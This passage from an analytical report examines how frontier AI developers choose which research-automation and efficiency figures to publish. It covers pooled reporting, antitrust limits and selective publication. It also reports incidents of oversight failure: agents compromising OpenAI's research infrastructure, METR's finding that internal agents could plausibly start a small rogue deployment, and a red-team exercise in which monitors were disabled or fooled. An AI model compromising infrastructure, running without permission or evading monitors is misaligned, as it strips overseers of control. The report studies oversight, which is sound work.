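The record on efficiency fits the pattern much less well. xAI's claim fits, but DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Meta advertised their efficiency while other companies had more capable models. Anthropic, by contrast, kept METR's estimates of its algorithmic progress secret, and OpenAI's September post gave no efficiency figure.

It is possible to rescue the claim by arguing that DeepSeek was ahead on efficiency even though it was behind on capability. This would be circular if the only evidence for its lead were its own cost figure. But DeepSeek let anyone download V3 and published details of its training, so outsiders can estimate the computation from the model's size. A common rule of thumb is six operations for each active parameter and each token (a short piece of text) in the training data:

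DeepSeek V3: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Llama 3.1 405B: 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

V3 matched or beat Meta's Llama 3.1 on most of the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, with less than a tenth of the training compute. DeepSeek therefore led Meta on compute efficiency at the end of 2024. Whether it also led OpenAI or Anthropic is unknown, because neither published its training compute. DeepSeek's disclosure contradicts the claim if "leading" means having the best model, but supports it, at least against Meta, if "leading" means using compute most efficiently.

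Meta's Muse Spark figure is harder to reconcile with the claim. It showed a large gain over the previous year, but no outsider could confirm that Meta was more efficient than its main rivals. As the two-company example in the first section showed, a company that starts out inefficient can report the larger yearly gain, so this can be the most flattering figure a lagging company has to publish.

### Does each company disclose where it looks strong?

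Most of the cases fit this version. DeepSeek advertised low costs, xAI and Meta advertised efficiency gains, and Anthropic advertised the share of its code written by the product it sells. Anthropic's June essay also reports a test in which Claude speeds up the training code for a small AI model. The average speedup rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026, while a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The task has a fixed goal and an automatic score, which suits current models. OpenAI found that high-level planning was still a minimal part of what its researchers' agents produced.

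However, almost any disclosure can look like strength to someone. After seeing Google's finding, an observer can count it against the claim because it is weak on automation, or for the claim because it is strong on safety. To test the claim properly, the observer would have to name the intended audience and predict what would impress it before seeing the figure. For a safety report, the prediction would be a finding of low risk, which Google published. Tested this way, the claim fits Anthropic and OpenAI less well, because both told policymakers that their research was becoming more automated, which could alarm those readers.

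OpenAI also disclosed embarrassing details in its post. Agents had compromised its research infrastructure in July, and the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI may have disclosed this to show that it responded responsibly, and a related incident was already public. But it also reported how often its agents needed help, which a company publishing only flattering figures would have had little reason to include.

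Anthropic's oversight figures are harder to classify. In August its monitoring system blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion decisions by AI agents, or about one in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, and the 50 or so most serious went to human reviewers. The low blocking rate could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed decisions it should have blocked. The public can't tell how flattering these figures are without knowing how often the monitors are wrong.

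On balance, this version explains more of the record than the claim about leaders does, largely because it allows for a lagging company being strong in some area. But it is also easier to defend whatever the record shows, so the fit is weaker evidence that it is right.

### Do companies publish outcomes and hide methods?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google mostly fit the pattern. They publish benchmark scores, the share of their code written by AI, or conclusions about research acceleration, but keep many of their training methods secret. The clearest case is METR's assessment of Anthropic. Anthropic allowed METR to publish the overall estimate but removed evidence about where the improvement came from.

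Chinese open-weight developers often did the reverse. DeepSeek described V3's design and training in detail and released the model, but its cost figure left out the experiments that led to the design. Moonshot published the Muon method and its efficiency gain. A developer that wants people to build on its models gains from explaining them, and one that is behind on capability has less to protect. Published methods may also impress potential recruits more than a percentage would. Meta also published the weights and training hours for its Llama models, so this openness was not unique to Chinese developers.

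The closed companies revealed some information about their computing, a subject that Chan and colleagues rated among the most sensitive. Anthropic published how it divided its computing between AI development and safety research during one week in July 2026, and warned that safety work often needs less computing. It was more willing to publish this breakdown than to let METR finish its own check of the same division. Anthropic chose the measure and the week it published, while METR might have reached a less convenient result.

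OpenAI gave only percentages, but these reveal more than they seem to. In one week in August, new security rules cut the chips that OpenAI allocated to reinforcement learning for Astra-class models by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. If A was the allocation to Astra-class models before the change and B the allocation to the rest, then:

0.172 × B ≈ 0.85 × 0.592 × A, so B ≈ 2.9 × A

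Astra-class models had therefore been using about a quarter of the chips in the workloads that OpenAI analysed. A competitor still can't work out the total number of chips, but it learns something about OpenAI's priorities that the company did not state directly.

Developers that sell access to closed models therefore generally publish outcomes and hide methods. This pattern doesn't hold across the whole industry, because a company's business model affects how much it loses when others learn its methods.

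### How little a few companies can prove

If three of six developers were ahead and only those three published a certain figure, that would be modest evidence that standing affects disclosure. There are 20 ways to choose three companies out of six, so this would happen by chance one time in 20. If one of the three publishers were behind instead, most of that evidence would disappear, because chance alone would put at least two leaders among the three half the time.

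A false match is more likely because "leading" can be defined in several ways. Capability, efficiency, automation and speed of improvement are all plausible measures, and people might choose different ones in good faith. An analyst who tried four unrelated measures would have about a 19% chance of finding at least one on which all three publishers were leaders.

The companies also influence one another, so they don't provide six independent tests of the pattern. OpenAI wrote that it hoped to encourage a norm of public disclosure, and Anthropic published its measures less than two weeks later. Anthropic may have been preparing them for months, or it may have hurried to avoid looking less open than OpenAI. Amodei's cost estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more clearly a response to a competitor.

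Figures that attract attention are also more likely to enter a comparison like this one. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes evidence on AI research automation as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure became famous, but a modest efficiency gain reported in the appendix of a technical paper could go unnoticed. If laggards more often put their figures in obscure places, they would seem to publish less than they do.

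Following one company as its position changes would remove some of these problems, because its culture and business model would differ less over time than they do between companies. For example, if Google overtook its rivals and then began to publish an acceleration factor, that would be better evidence for the claim about leaders than another comparison of Google with Anthropic. It still wouldn't be conclusive, since Google's research might also have sped up, giving the company something new to report.

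## Why is an industry-wide figure less sensitive, and when does it still expose a company?

Chan and colleagues expect compute efficiency gains to be less sensitive when reported as an industry-wide aggregate, without individual companies' figures. That is plausible when many companies of similar size contribute. But only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, and with so few contributors, a company can sometimes work out a rival's figure by subtraction.

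### What pooling hides and what it keeps

Suppose five developers improved their compute efficiency by factors of 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 and 3.5 last year, and a government publishes only the average, 2.5. Readers learn roughly how fast the field is moving but not which company came last, so the one at 1.5 avoids embarrassment. Rivals of the company at 3.5 don't learn that such a large gain is possible, let alone which part of its strategy produced it.

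Pooling protects companies much less when a figure reflects badly on all of them. If AI agents had tried to sabotage experiments at all five companies, a combined count would still alarm the public and might lead to new rules for the whole industry.

An industry-wide average also removes the reward for a good result, since a company whose own figure is 3.5 can't impress recruits or investors with an average of 2.5. Even a small burden, such as the staff time needed to prepare the figure, may then be enough to keep a company from taking part. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, call the monitoring of AI research automation a collective action problem. They expect individual companies to hesitate to develop or share such metrics alone, because of competition and worries about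 regulation and reputation. They suggest voluntary industry-wide commitments or information-sharing agreements that a government helps to arrange.

The result also depends on which quantity is averaged. If one company cuts the computation it needs by 50% and another by 90%, the average cut is 70%, which is a 3.3-fold gain in efficiency. But averaging the two companies' efficiency gains, which are twofold and tenfold, gives a sixfold gain. Anyone who publishes a pooled figure needs to say which calculation produced it.

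### The proposal for confidential reporting

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting systems, "potentially in the form of industry-wide aggregates". They name four promising metrics: AI use in high-stakes decisions, the division of computing, attempts by AI systems to subvert research, and the capital share of research spending. They rate the first two as highly sensitive, so companies are unlikely to publish them without some protection. Compute efficiency is not on the list, presumably because they thought some companies would publish it anyway.

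The proposal is one line in a table of recommendations and doesn't specify how many companies a pool needs, or whether officials would see each company's figures or only the total. If officials see each company's figures, pooling limits only what rivals and the public learn.

Some of the four metrics are easier to combine than others. Capital share is the simplest, because companies already track research spending for budgets and tax. Companies may categorize their computing differently, so a total for "experiments" could include different kinds of work from each company. A count of subversion attempts depends on how hard each company looks for them, so a company with better monitoring might report more incidents than one whose models attempt subversion more often. Chan and colleagues warn that combined figures could mislead unless companies use standard measurement methods.

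### Working out a rival's figure

Suppose three companies report efficiency gains and the published average is 2.5, so the total is 7.5. A company whose own figure is 3.0 can work out that the other two add up to 4.5. If neither rival became less efficient, each must have a figure between 1 and 3.5. With only two companies and the same average, the total is 5.0 and the rival's figure is exactly 2.0.

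Changes in membership can expose a company to everyone, including people who contributed nothing. Suppose four companies average 2.5, a fifth joins, and the average moves to 2.7:

5 × 2.7 − 4 × 2.5 = 13.5 − 10 = 3.5

The newcomer's figure must be 3.5. This is exact only if the other four companies' figures stay the same, as they would if the fifth company sent its data late and the government revised that year's average. If the two averages were for different years, the other figures would change too, and the subtraction would give only a rough estimate. Two averages for the same year, such as one for all developers and one for American developers, also reveal a company's figure if only one developer is foreign.

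An industry-wide figure can also expose a company that withholds its own figure if the other contributors publish theirs. If three of four contributors do so under the same definition, anyone can calculate the fourth company's figure from the industry-wide one.

### The tests statistical offices use

National statistical offices face the same problem when they publish sales or employment for an industry with few firms. They generally apply some combination of three tests to a total, and if the total fails, they withhold it or merge it with another.

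The simplest test is a minimum number of contributors, often three, because with only two, each can subtract its own figure from the total to get the other's. A dominance rule limits the share of the total that can come from the largest contributor or the largest few, because if one company accounts for 95% of a total, the total is nearly that company's figure.

The p-percent rule asks how closely the second-largest contributor could estimate the largest one's figure. The second-largest is the greatest threat because it can subtract the most. What is left after the subtraction is the largest figure plus those of all the smaller contributors, so the smaller ones' combined amount is the error in the estimate. The total is unsafe if:

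combined amount of the smaller contributors ÷ largest contributor's amount < p ÷ 100

If four companies have 60, 25, 10 and 5 units of computing, the published total is 100. The second company can subtract its own 25 and conclude that the largest has at most 75. That estimate is 15 units too high, an error of 25% of the largest company's actual amount. Because the error is more than 10%, the total is safe to publish at p = 10.

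If four companies contribute 70, 27, 2 and 1 to a total of 100, the second company can subtract its own 27 and calculate that the largest contributed at most 73. That is only 3 too high, or about 4% of 70, so the total is unsafe to publish. A rule requiring at least three contributors would have allowed both totals.

These tests were designed for amounts that can be anything from zero upwards, but AI developers often know enough about one another to narrow that range. Suppose three companies have efficiency gains of 3.0, 2.5 and 2.0. The company at 2.5 can calculate that the other two total 5.0. As an upper limit on the largest figure, 5.0 is 67% too high, which easily passes at p = 10. But if the company assumes that every developer gained something, the smallest figure must be above 1 and the largest below 4.0, which reduces the error to 33%. Knowledge from former colleagues or from tests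 of a rival's model could reduce it further.

### Information exchange under competition law

Pooling companies' figures may raise antitrust concerns even when the pool hides each company's figure well by statistical standards. US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and exchanging information can help competitors keep prices high or output low without an explicit agreement.

For nearly three decades, American companies had a simple guide to what data they could safely exchange. In 1996 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) described a "safety zone" for health-care providers who exchanged data on prices and costs. The law firm WSGR summarises its conditions as at least five participants, none supplying more than 25% of the data, and statistics based on data at least three months old. Companies in other industries also used the guide, according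 to American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges*. The agencies might examine an exchange outside the zone case by case, but it was not automatically illegal.

The FTC and the Department of Justice withdrew the policy in 2023 and their broader guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. In early 2026 they opened an inquiry into replacement guidance and asked whether it should cover information and data sharing. The agencies were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

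Frontier developers could have met the old minimum of five participants if OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, the company behind the Grok models, had all taken part. But if any one of them left, the rest would fall outside the zone. Chinese developers could replace a company that left, though they seem unlikely to send confidential figures to the US government. A yearly metric would easily meet the age condition.

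The 25% limit is the hardest condition to meet. In a simple average of five companies, each counts for 20%, which is under the limit. In a total, such as all the computing that the five use for research, the largest company could contribute at most a quarter more than the average company, and developers probably differ by more than that. Five of them might therefore have been able to pool an average efficiency gain within the zone, but probably not their computing or spending.

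The most detailed recent sign of what the government will accept is its case against Agri Stats, an Indiana company that collected figures from competing chicken, pork and turkey processors and sold them reports comparing their costs, output and prices. In its complaint, printed in the Federal Register's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026), the government called these reports "loosely anonymized". A processor could divide its own sales of a product by the industry total to find its market share, 19% in one example. The government also said that comparisons with average prices were particularly valuable when only a few processors, sometimes just two, sold a product.

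In May 2026 the government filed a proposed settlement. Under its terms, WSGR reports, Agri Stats must stop reporting sales data. Where its other reports cover at least half of US sales in a segment, each pooled figure must combine data from at least three processors, with none supplying more than 70%. Data must be at least 45 days old on average, or 90 days for production decisions. Agri Stats also can't publish lists or rankings of participants, because they could help a processor identify its rivals.

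The table applies the old safety zone, the new settlement's limits and the p-percent rule to the same totals, assuming the data are old enough.

| Shares of the total | p-percent rule at p = 10 | Former safety zone | Agri Stats limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | Safe | Inside | Met |
| 60, 25, 10, 5 | Safe | Outside | Met |
| 70, 27, 2, 1 | Unsafe | Outside | Just met |

In the last row, a total could meet the settlement's numerical limits and still let the second-largest company estimate the largest one's figure to within about 4%. These limits would therefore be a poor model for a pool dominated by one or two AI developers.

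The settlement applies only to Agri Stats, and WSGR warns against reading it as a revival of the safety zone. Mondaq's *Crying Fowl* describes a Department of Justice filing in a separate case about frozen potato products. The department argued that courts should ask whether an exchange would tend to suppress competition, even if the data were pooled, anonymous or old. A developer therefore can't assume that averaging makes an exchange legal. The American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record*, on possible new guidance, proposed a new safety zone based on a minimum number of companies, a maximum share for each, or both.

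Efficiency gains are not prices, but they may still be competitively sensitive. A 2022 settlement with several meat processors defined competitively sensitive information broadly enough to include information about innovation. A pooled figure can also affect how hard companies compete. According to the complaint, the head of the chicken producer Sanderson Farms told investors in 2009 that it made no sense to raise production, since Agri Stats data showed that "nobody's going to ramp up". AI developers could similarly slow down if a pooled figure reassured them that no rival was accelerating. People who want slower AI development might welcome this, but antitrust officials could see it as companies holding back together.

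Companies already faced this risk in September 2026. Scripps News reported on a lawsuit that accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers (*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive had asked for antitrust permission to let rivals coordinate a slower pace. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new regulations, though he said this was his personal opinion (Godoy, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, 2026).

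Antitrust experts who answered a question for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed an exemption too, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. Some suggested business review letters, in which the Department of Justice tells a company whether it expects to challenge a plan. They were discussing agreements to slow development, which are much riskier than a published statistic, but companies that wanted to pool figures could also ask for a letter first. The risk is probably even lower if each company reports separately to a government, which then publishes the average, because the companies don't need to make an agreement with each other.

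The law also limits one solution to the collective action problem, which is to share the pooled figures only with companies that contribute data. Agri Stats gave processors a reason to contribute by selling its reports only to those that did. The settlement requires it to sell the reports to anyone in the United States. If AI developers can read the average without contributing, each may prefer to let the others supply the data.

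### METR's four-company report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* shows what companies will allow when an outsider combines their information, though it pools findings rather than numbers. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) described a plan to assess each company as a whole and combine the results into a public assessment of the industry. The evaluators studied Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February 16 and March 16, 2026.

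Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and to private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, which then approved what private information METR could disclose. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It judged that they could not make one highly robust against attempts to stop it.

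METR let companies have private information anonymised or redacted, and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between them. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) combined incidents from companies' private reports, public documents and METR's own tests in one chart. But METR did link Anthropic by name to a weakness. A METR researcher working inside the company played the part of a misbehaving AI and disabled or fooled the monitoring systems with modest effort. METR added that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes.

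The four companies had no right to approve the final text. METR said it had noted every important redaction, but it mentioned only those it judged highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Companies removed several interesting supporting details without a note in the text, and METR left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its assessment.

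Companies could also withdraw silently before approving the use of their information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. A withdrawal can distort an average, too. If the company with a figure of 1.5 left the pool of five described earlier, the average would rise from 2.5 to 2.75 even though no company had improved.

Anthropic allowed this four-company report to appear with few important redactions, but later removed most of the key evidence from METR's assessment of Anthropic alone. Pooling may therefore make companies more open, but the comparison is only suggestive because the later assessment covered the pace of progress, a subject more useful to rivals, and the agreements and depth of access also differed.

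Some assessments of a single company have also had few redactions. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the evaluators had seen a version of an Anthropic risk report with five passages that the public version left out. A figure's sensitivity may therefore depend more on its subject than on how many companies it covers. A better test would be to ask several developers for the same metric twice, once to publish under their own names and once to include in an average, and compare how many agreed to each.

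### What an average can miss

The most advanced company may matter more than the average one, because a sudden acceleration could begin there. Suppose all five developers improve their models at twice some earlier rate. The next year the leader's acceleration factor rises to 4 while the other four slip to 1.5:

(4 + 4 × 1.5) ÷ 5 = 2

The average is still 2, and a reader would conclude that nothing had happened.

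A similar problem affects the warning signs that governments might use. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise their longer-term assumptions if AI systems substantially automate more than 50% of AI research. If one company reached 60% and four others were at 20%, the average across the five would be 28%, well below that threshold.

Publishing the highest figure next to the average would reveal the leading company's acceleration, but readers could often guess which company it was from public test scores. A safer compromise is to publish how many companies have passed a set level. For example, "one of five is above 3" would reveal the acceleration without giving the leader's exact figure, although rivals might still guess which company leads and speed up in response.

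False figures are also harder to spot in a pooled average. If one of five companies has a gain of 4 but reports 2, the average falls by only 0.4, and outsiders can't tell that anything is wrong. When a company publishes a figure under its own name, employees, customers and rivals can compare it with what they know. Chan and colleagues warn that companies might understate automation because they fear government intervention, and pooling would make that easier to hide.

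The organisation that runs the pool can check the figures. Agri Stats took data directly from the processors' accounts and audited them. The complaint treated these audits as part of the harm, because they helped competitors trust one another's figures and so made coordination easier. A government or independent evaluator could check AI developers' figures without that problem if it kept the details from rivals, but it would need access to each company's records.

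### Ranges, delays and secure computation

A pool can reveal less about its members by publishing a less precise figure. If two companies' average is published as 2.5, rounded to one decimal place, a company at 3.0 can still place its rival between 1.9 and 2.1. Rounding to the nearest half widens this range to between 1.5 and 2.5. In the example of the fifth company that joins, rounding both averages to one decimal place means that its figure could be anywhere from about 3.05 to 3.95. But rounding also hides smaller changes from readers, so a rise from 2.3 to 2.7 would not show if the average were rounded to the nearest half.

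A pool can also delay publication, since old figures help rivals less. If efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, a company can reach the same performance with about 20% less computation after three months and 60% less after a year. But a year-old figure would come too late to warn anyone of a sudden acceleration. Companies could reduce this problem by reporting to a government at once and letting it publish the average later.

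Secure multiparty computation lets companies calculate a total without showing their figures to anyone, even the organiser. Boston employers used it in the 2010s to pool pay data for a study of the gender wage gap. In a simple version, each company splits its figure into random parts that add up to the true number, keeps one part and sends one to each of the other companies.

| | Part held by A | Part held by B | Part held by C | Sum |
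|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A's figure | 7.1 | −5.3 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Company B's figure | −1.4 | 6.0 | −2.1 | 2.5 |
| Company C's figure | 0.8 | −3.9 | 5.1 | 2.0 |
| Total | 6.5 | −3.2 | 4.2 | 7.5 |

Each company adds up the parts it holds and announces only that total. The three totals add up to 7.5, giving the correct average of 2.5. Company B holds −5.3 from A but cannot infer A's figure from it, because A could have chosen any number for that part. Real systems use the same principle but choose the random parts more carefully.

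This method keeps the figures private while the companies combine them, but the result can still reveal information about them. Company A can subtract its own 3.0 from the total and learn that the others add up to 4.5. The method also doesn't stop a company from entering a false number, and it makes auditing harder because no organiser sees the inputs.

More complex versions can answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether any company's acceleration factor has passed 3. This would warn governments about a high figure at the leading company, which an average can hide, without any company handing over its figure. The companies would first have to agree on how to measure the factor, and if the answer were yes, officials would still have to find out which company it was.

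## How reliable are figures that companies choose to publish?

Secure computation can't stop a company from entering a false number, and a company can also mislead people without lying. It can publish an accurate figure that measures something other than research speed, or publish only its good results. When a figure is close to a threshold that would oblige the company to act, the company can choose words that hide how close it is. These problems need separate treatment, because a better definition would improve a poor measure but wouldn't reveal the results a company withholds.

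### Why a share of code is not a research speed-up

AI can write 90% of the code at two companies while one produces no more code than before and the other produces ten times as much. This would happen if engineers at both used to write 100 lines a day each, and those at the first company now write 10 and accept 90 from an AI system, while those at the second still write 100 and accept 900. The first company's engineers may have gained time for other work, or they may spend that time checking what the AI wrote.

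Code per engineer is a better measure, but more code may not lead to more finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They used records of the developers' activity and AI use to compare those who took up each new kind of tool with similar developers. Commits, which are saved changes to code, rose 40% with tools that complete a line as the developer types. The cumulative rise was 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with autonomous ones. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and releases by 30%. In four app marketplaces, they found a moderate increase in new apps and no increase in total usage.

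The researchers attribute the shrinking effect to human bottlenecks between writing code and releasing it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. The elasticity measures how easily more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. At 0, a company needs the two in fixed proportions. At 1 or above, extra AI can keep raising output without limit even if human effort stays the same.

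A standard formula shows what 0.25 implies. Give AI and human effort equal weight, raise the AI part to 2.8 times its old level (a 180% increase) and hold the human part fixed. The exponent is 1 − 1/0.25 = −3, so output becomes:

(0.5 × 2.8⁻³ + 0.5 × 1⁻³)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.24 times its old level

Even infinitely fast coding would raise output by only 26%. This calculation assumes equal weights, but the result is close to the 30% rise in releases.

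*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found a bottleneck in code review at firms that adopted coding agents. The study used 300 million work events from 718 firms, recorded between January 2021 and March 2026, to compare firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all. After firms adopted coding agents, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests (bundles of changes that an engineer submits for review) rose by 23%. Yet the number of completed tasks did not rise by a statistically significant amount, and the estimates rule out a gain of more than 12%. The study found no sign that tasks had become bigger, which would have hidden a real gain. Code reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent a larger share of changes back for revision.

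They found much smaller coding gains than Demirer and colleagues did, probably because some people at a firm that adopts a tool rarely use it. But in both studies, most of the extra code did not lead to extra output.

Neither study covers research at a frontier AI developer, where the loss could be smaller or larger. Anthropic's engineers have better models than most programmers and can use AI to review code as well as write it. But AI experiments need scarce chips, a bottleneck that ordinary software lacks. As Brinsa points out, a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run.

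Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal view, asked what Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code implies about researchers' real output. One example in the discussion of his post is a researcher who spends half the day on code and half on everything else, with each piece of research needing a fixed amount of both. Even if coding became instantaneous, the researcher could do only twice as much research, which would need twice as much code. Doing the same research faster therefore can't explain an eightfold rise. Some of the increase must be longer code, or code that nobody would have bothered to write before. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

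Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 (*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, 2025). Respondents estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise, including documentation, extra testing and convenient but inessential charts. Some of this work may be valuable, but it was a low priority when staff had to do it by hand.

New work that a company takes on because of AI distorts figures on the share of research that AI does. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog objected that these figures ignore how AI changes the work a company chooses to do. If staff do 100 tasks and an AI system then adds 100 minor ones and does them alone, AI does half of the company's tasks, although the original 100 take as long as before.

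When people repeat better measures, they can leave out the qualifications. METR's acceleration factor covered well-specified tasks and used March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. AP reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but that sentence included neither qualification.

### What staff report about their own speed

People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. The best-known evidence is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a METR trial by Becker, Rush and colleagues. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI.

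The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and after finishing they believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest, since the developers mostly used AI models from late 2024 and early 2025. The misjudgement matters more for surveys, because people who had just done the work were wrong even about whether AI had saved them time.

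METR began a follow-up trial in August 2025 and announced in February 2026 that it would change the design. Developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, though both confidence intervals included no effect. METR thought the true gains were probably larger. Some developers refused to join because they would have had to do part of their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. The trial therefore lost many of the people and tasks that benefited most. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Although self-reports may exaggerate the effect of AI, an experiment can understate it when people choose whether to take part and which tasks to include.

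Similar doubts apply to Anthropic's March 2026 staff poll, in which the median answer was about four times as much output. Developers in the 2025 trial believed they were working at 1.25 times their normal speed (1 ÷ 0.80) when they were actually working at 0.84 times (1 ÷ 1.19), so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's researchers made the same error, their real gain would be about 2.7-fold. This correction is only illustrative, because these researchers have far more experience with AI and much better models. They could be more accurate, or more inclined to overrate a product their employer sells.

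Progress doesn't speed up in proportion to output per researcher. By Cotra's square-root rule, a 2.7-fold gain in labour speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.6, and a fourfold gain doubles it. The poll also compared Mythos Preview with having no AI, whereas METR's acceleration factor compares the present with a period when researchers already used AI, so the two figures would differ even if both were accurate.

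Survey wording can also bias answers downward. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults with the survey. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

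Someone who put the chance at 1% would have had to tick the same box as someone who put it at 45%, a difference that matters greatly when the risk could be catastrophic. If all 16 people had put the chance at 45%, Anthropic could have reported that every one of them considered it unlikely.

METR also objected to the survey's framing. Staff read at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling a higher safety level in or out. The key question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. Five people still gave an answer other than the lowest one. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been forecasting something else or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. Nobody questioned the people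 whose answers implied low risk, so the follow-ups could only move the result toward lower risk.

Anthropic then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR treated this as a significant issue in its original review, and prepared an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording. METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but only because of evidence beyond the survey, including its own tests and the lack of credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research.

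METR also criticized the argument for considering only full automation. If AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction, progress could still speed up enormously, yet every respondent could truthfully have answered that the model could not replace a researcher.

### When only good results appear

Accurate and well-defined figures can still mislead as a group. Five firms improve their compute efficiency by factors of 1.2, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 in a year, and only the top two publish:

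visible average = (2.5 + 3.0) ÷ 2 = 2.75

true average = (1.2 + 1.5 + 2.0 + 2.5 + 3.0) ÷ 5 = 2.04

The error grows if someone uses the average to forecast. A firm that improved 2.75-fold each year would improve about 7.6-fold in two years, compared with 4.2-fold at the true average.

This is selection bias, and a reader who knows how many firms are silent can partly correct for it. If the three silent firms all gained less than 2.5-fold and none became less efficient, the true average must lie between these limits:

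lowest = (5.5 + 3 × 1.0) ÷ 5 = 1.7

highest = (5.5 + 3 × 2.5) ÷ 5 = 2.6

The whole range is below 2.75, the average of the published figures. But the correction works only if firms that don't publish have worse results, and leading firms sometimes have their own reasons not to publish. If the firms at 2.0 and 2.5 published and the one at 3.0 did not, a reader who made the same assumption would rule out the fastest firm's true figure.

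A change in who publishes can also create a false trend. If all five firms repeat their gains the next year, but the firm at 2.0 starts publishing alongside the other two, the published average falls from 2.75 to 2.5. This looks like a slowdown, even though no firm's gain has changed and the public has more information than before.

A company can select among its own results in the same way. The best-documented case concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, which developers often quote when they launch a model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues reported that a few developers could test many unreleased models there and publish only the score they liked. The researchers counted 27 private variants that Meta tested in the months before it released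 Llama 4.

In a test of how much luck could contribute, two identical copies of one model received ratings of 1069 and 1052. If a developer entered 27 equally good variants, and each rating had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-rated variant would on average appear about 20 points better than it was.

Singh and colleagues also estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the voting data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. In one experiment, training on such data improved a model's performance on a related test by up to 112%. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete with those of the companies they criticised, though others were at universities.

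LMArena, which runs the site, replied that it invited every developer to submit models, and that those who chose to submit fewer had not been treated unfairly. It objected that the 112% gain came from a separate test graded by an AI model, so the figure did not measure the effect on human votes. Armand Joulin, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disputed the paper's count for Google, saying the company had submitted only one version of its Gemma 3 model for testing before release.

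LMArena's defence is partly convincing when the variants really differ. Choosing the one people prefer is then ordinary product development, and new votes on the released model will gradually remove the part of its rating that came from luck. But the public still doesn't see the other 26 results, and new votes correct the rating only if the developer releases the model it tested. Meta advertised that an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on the site, but the version people could download ranked 32nd when LMArena added it. LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and changed its own rules.

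Selective publication is easier to detect on Chatbot Arena than in most internal metrics, because an outside organisation ran the tests and researchers could recover much of the record. If a developer calculates its efficiency gain in 27 ways and publishes only the highest result, only its own staff will know about the other 26.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

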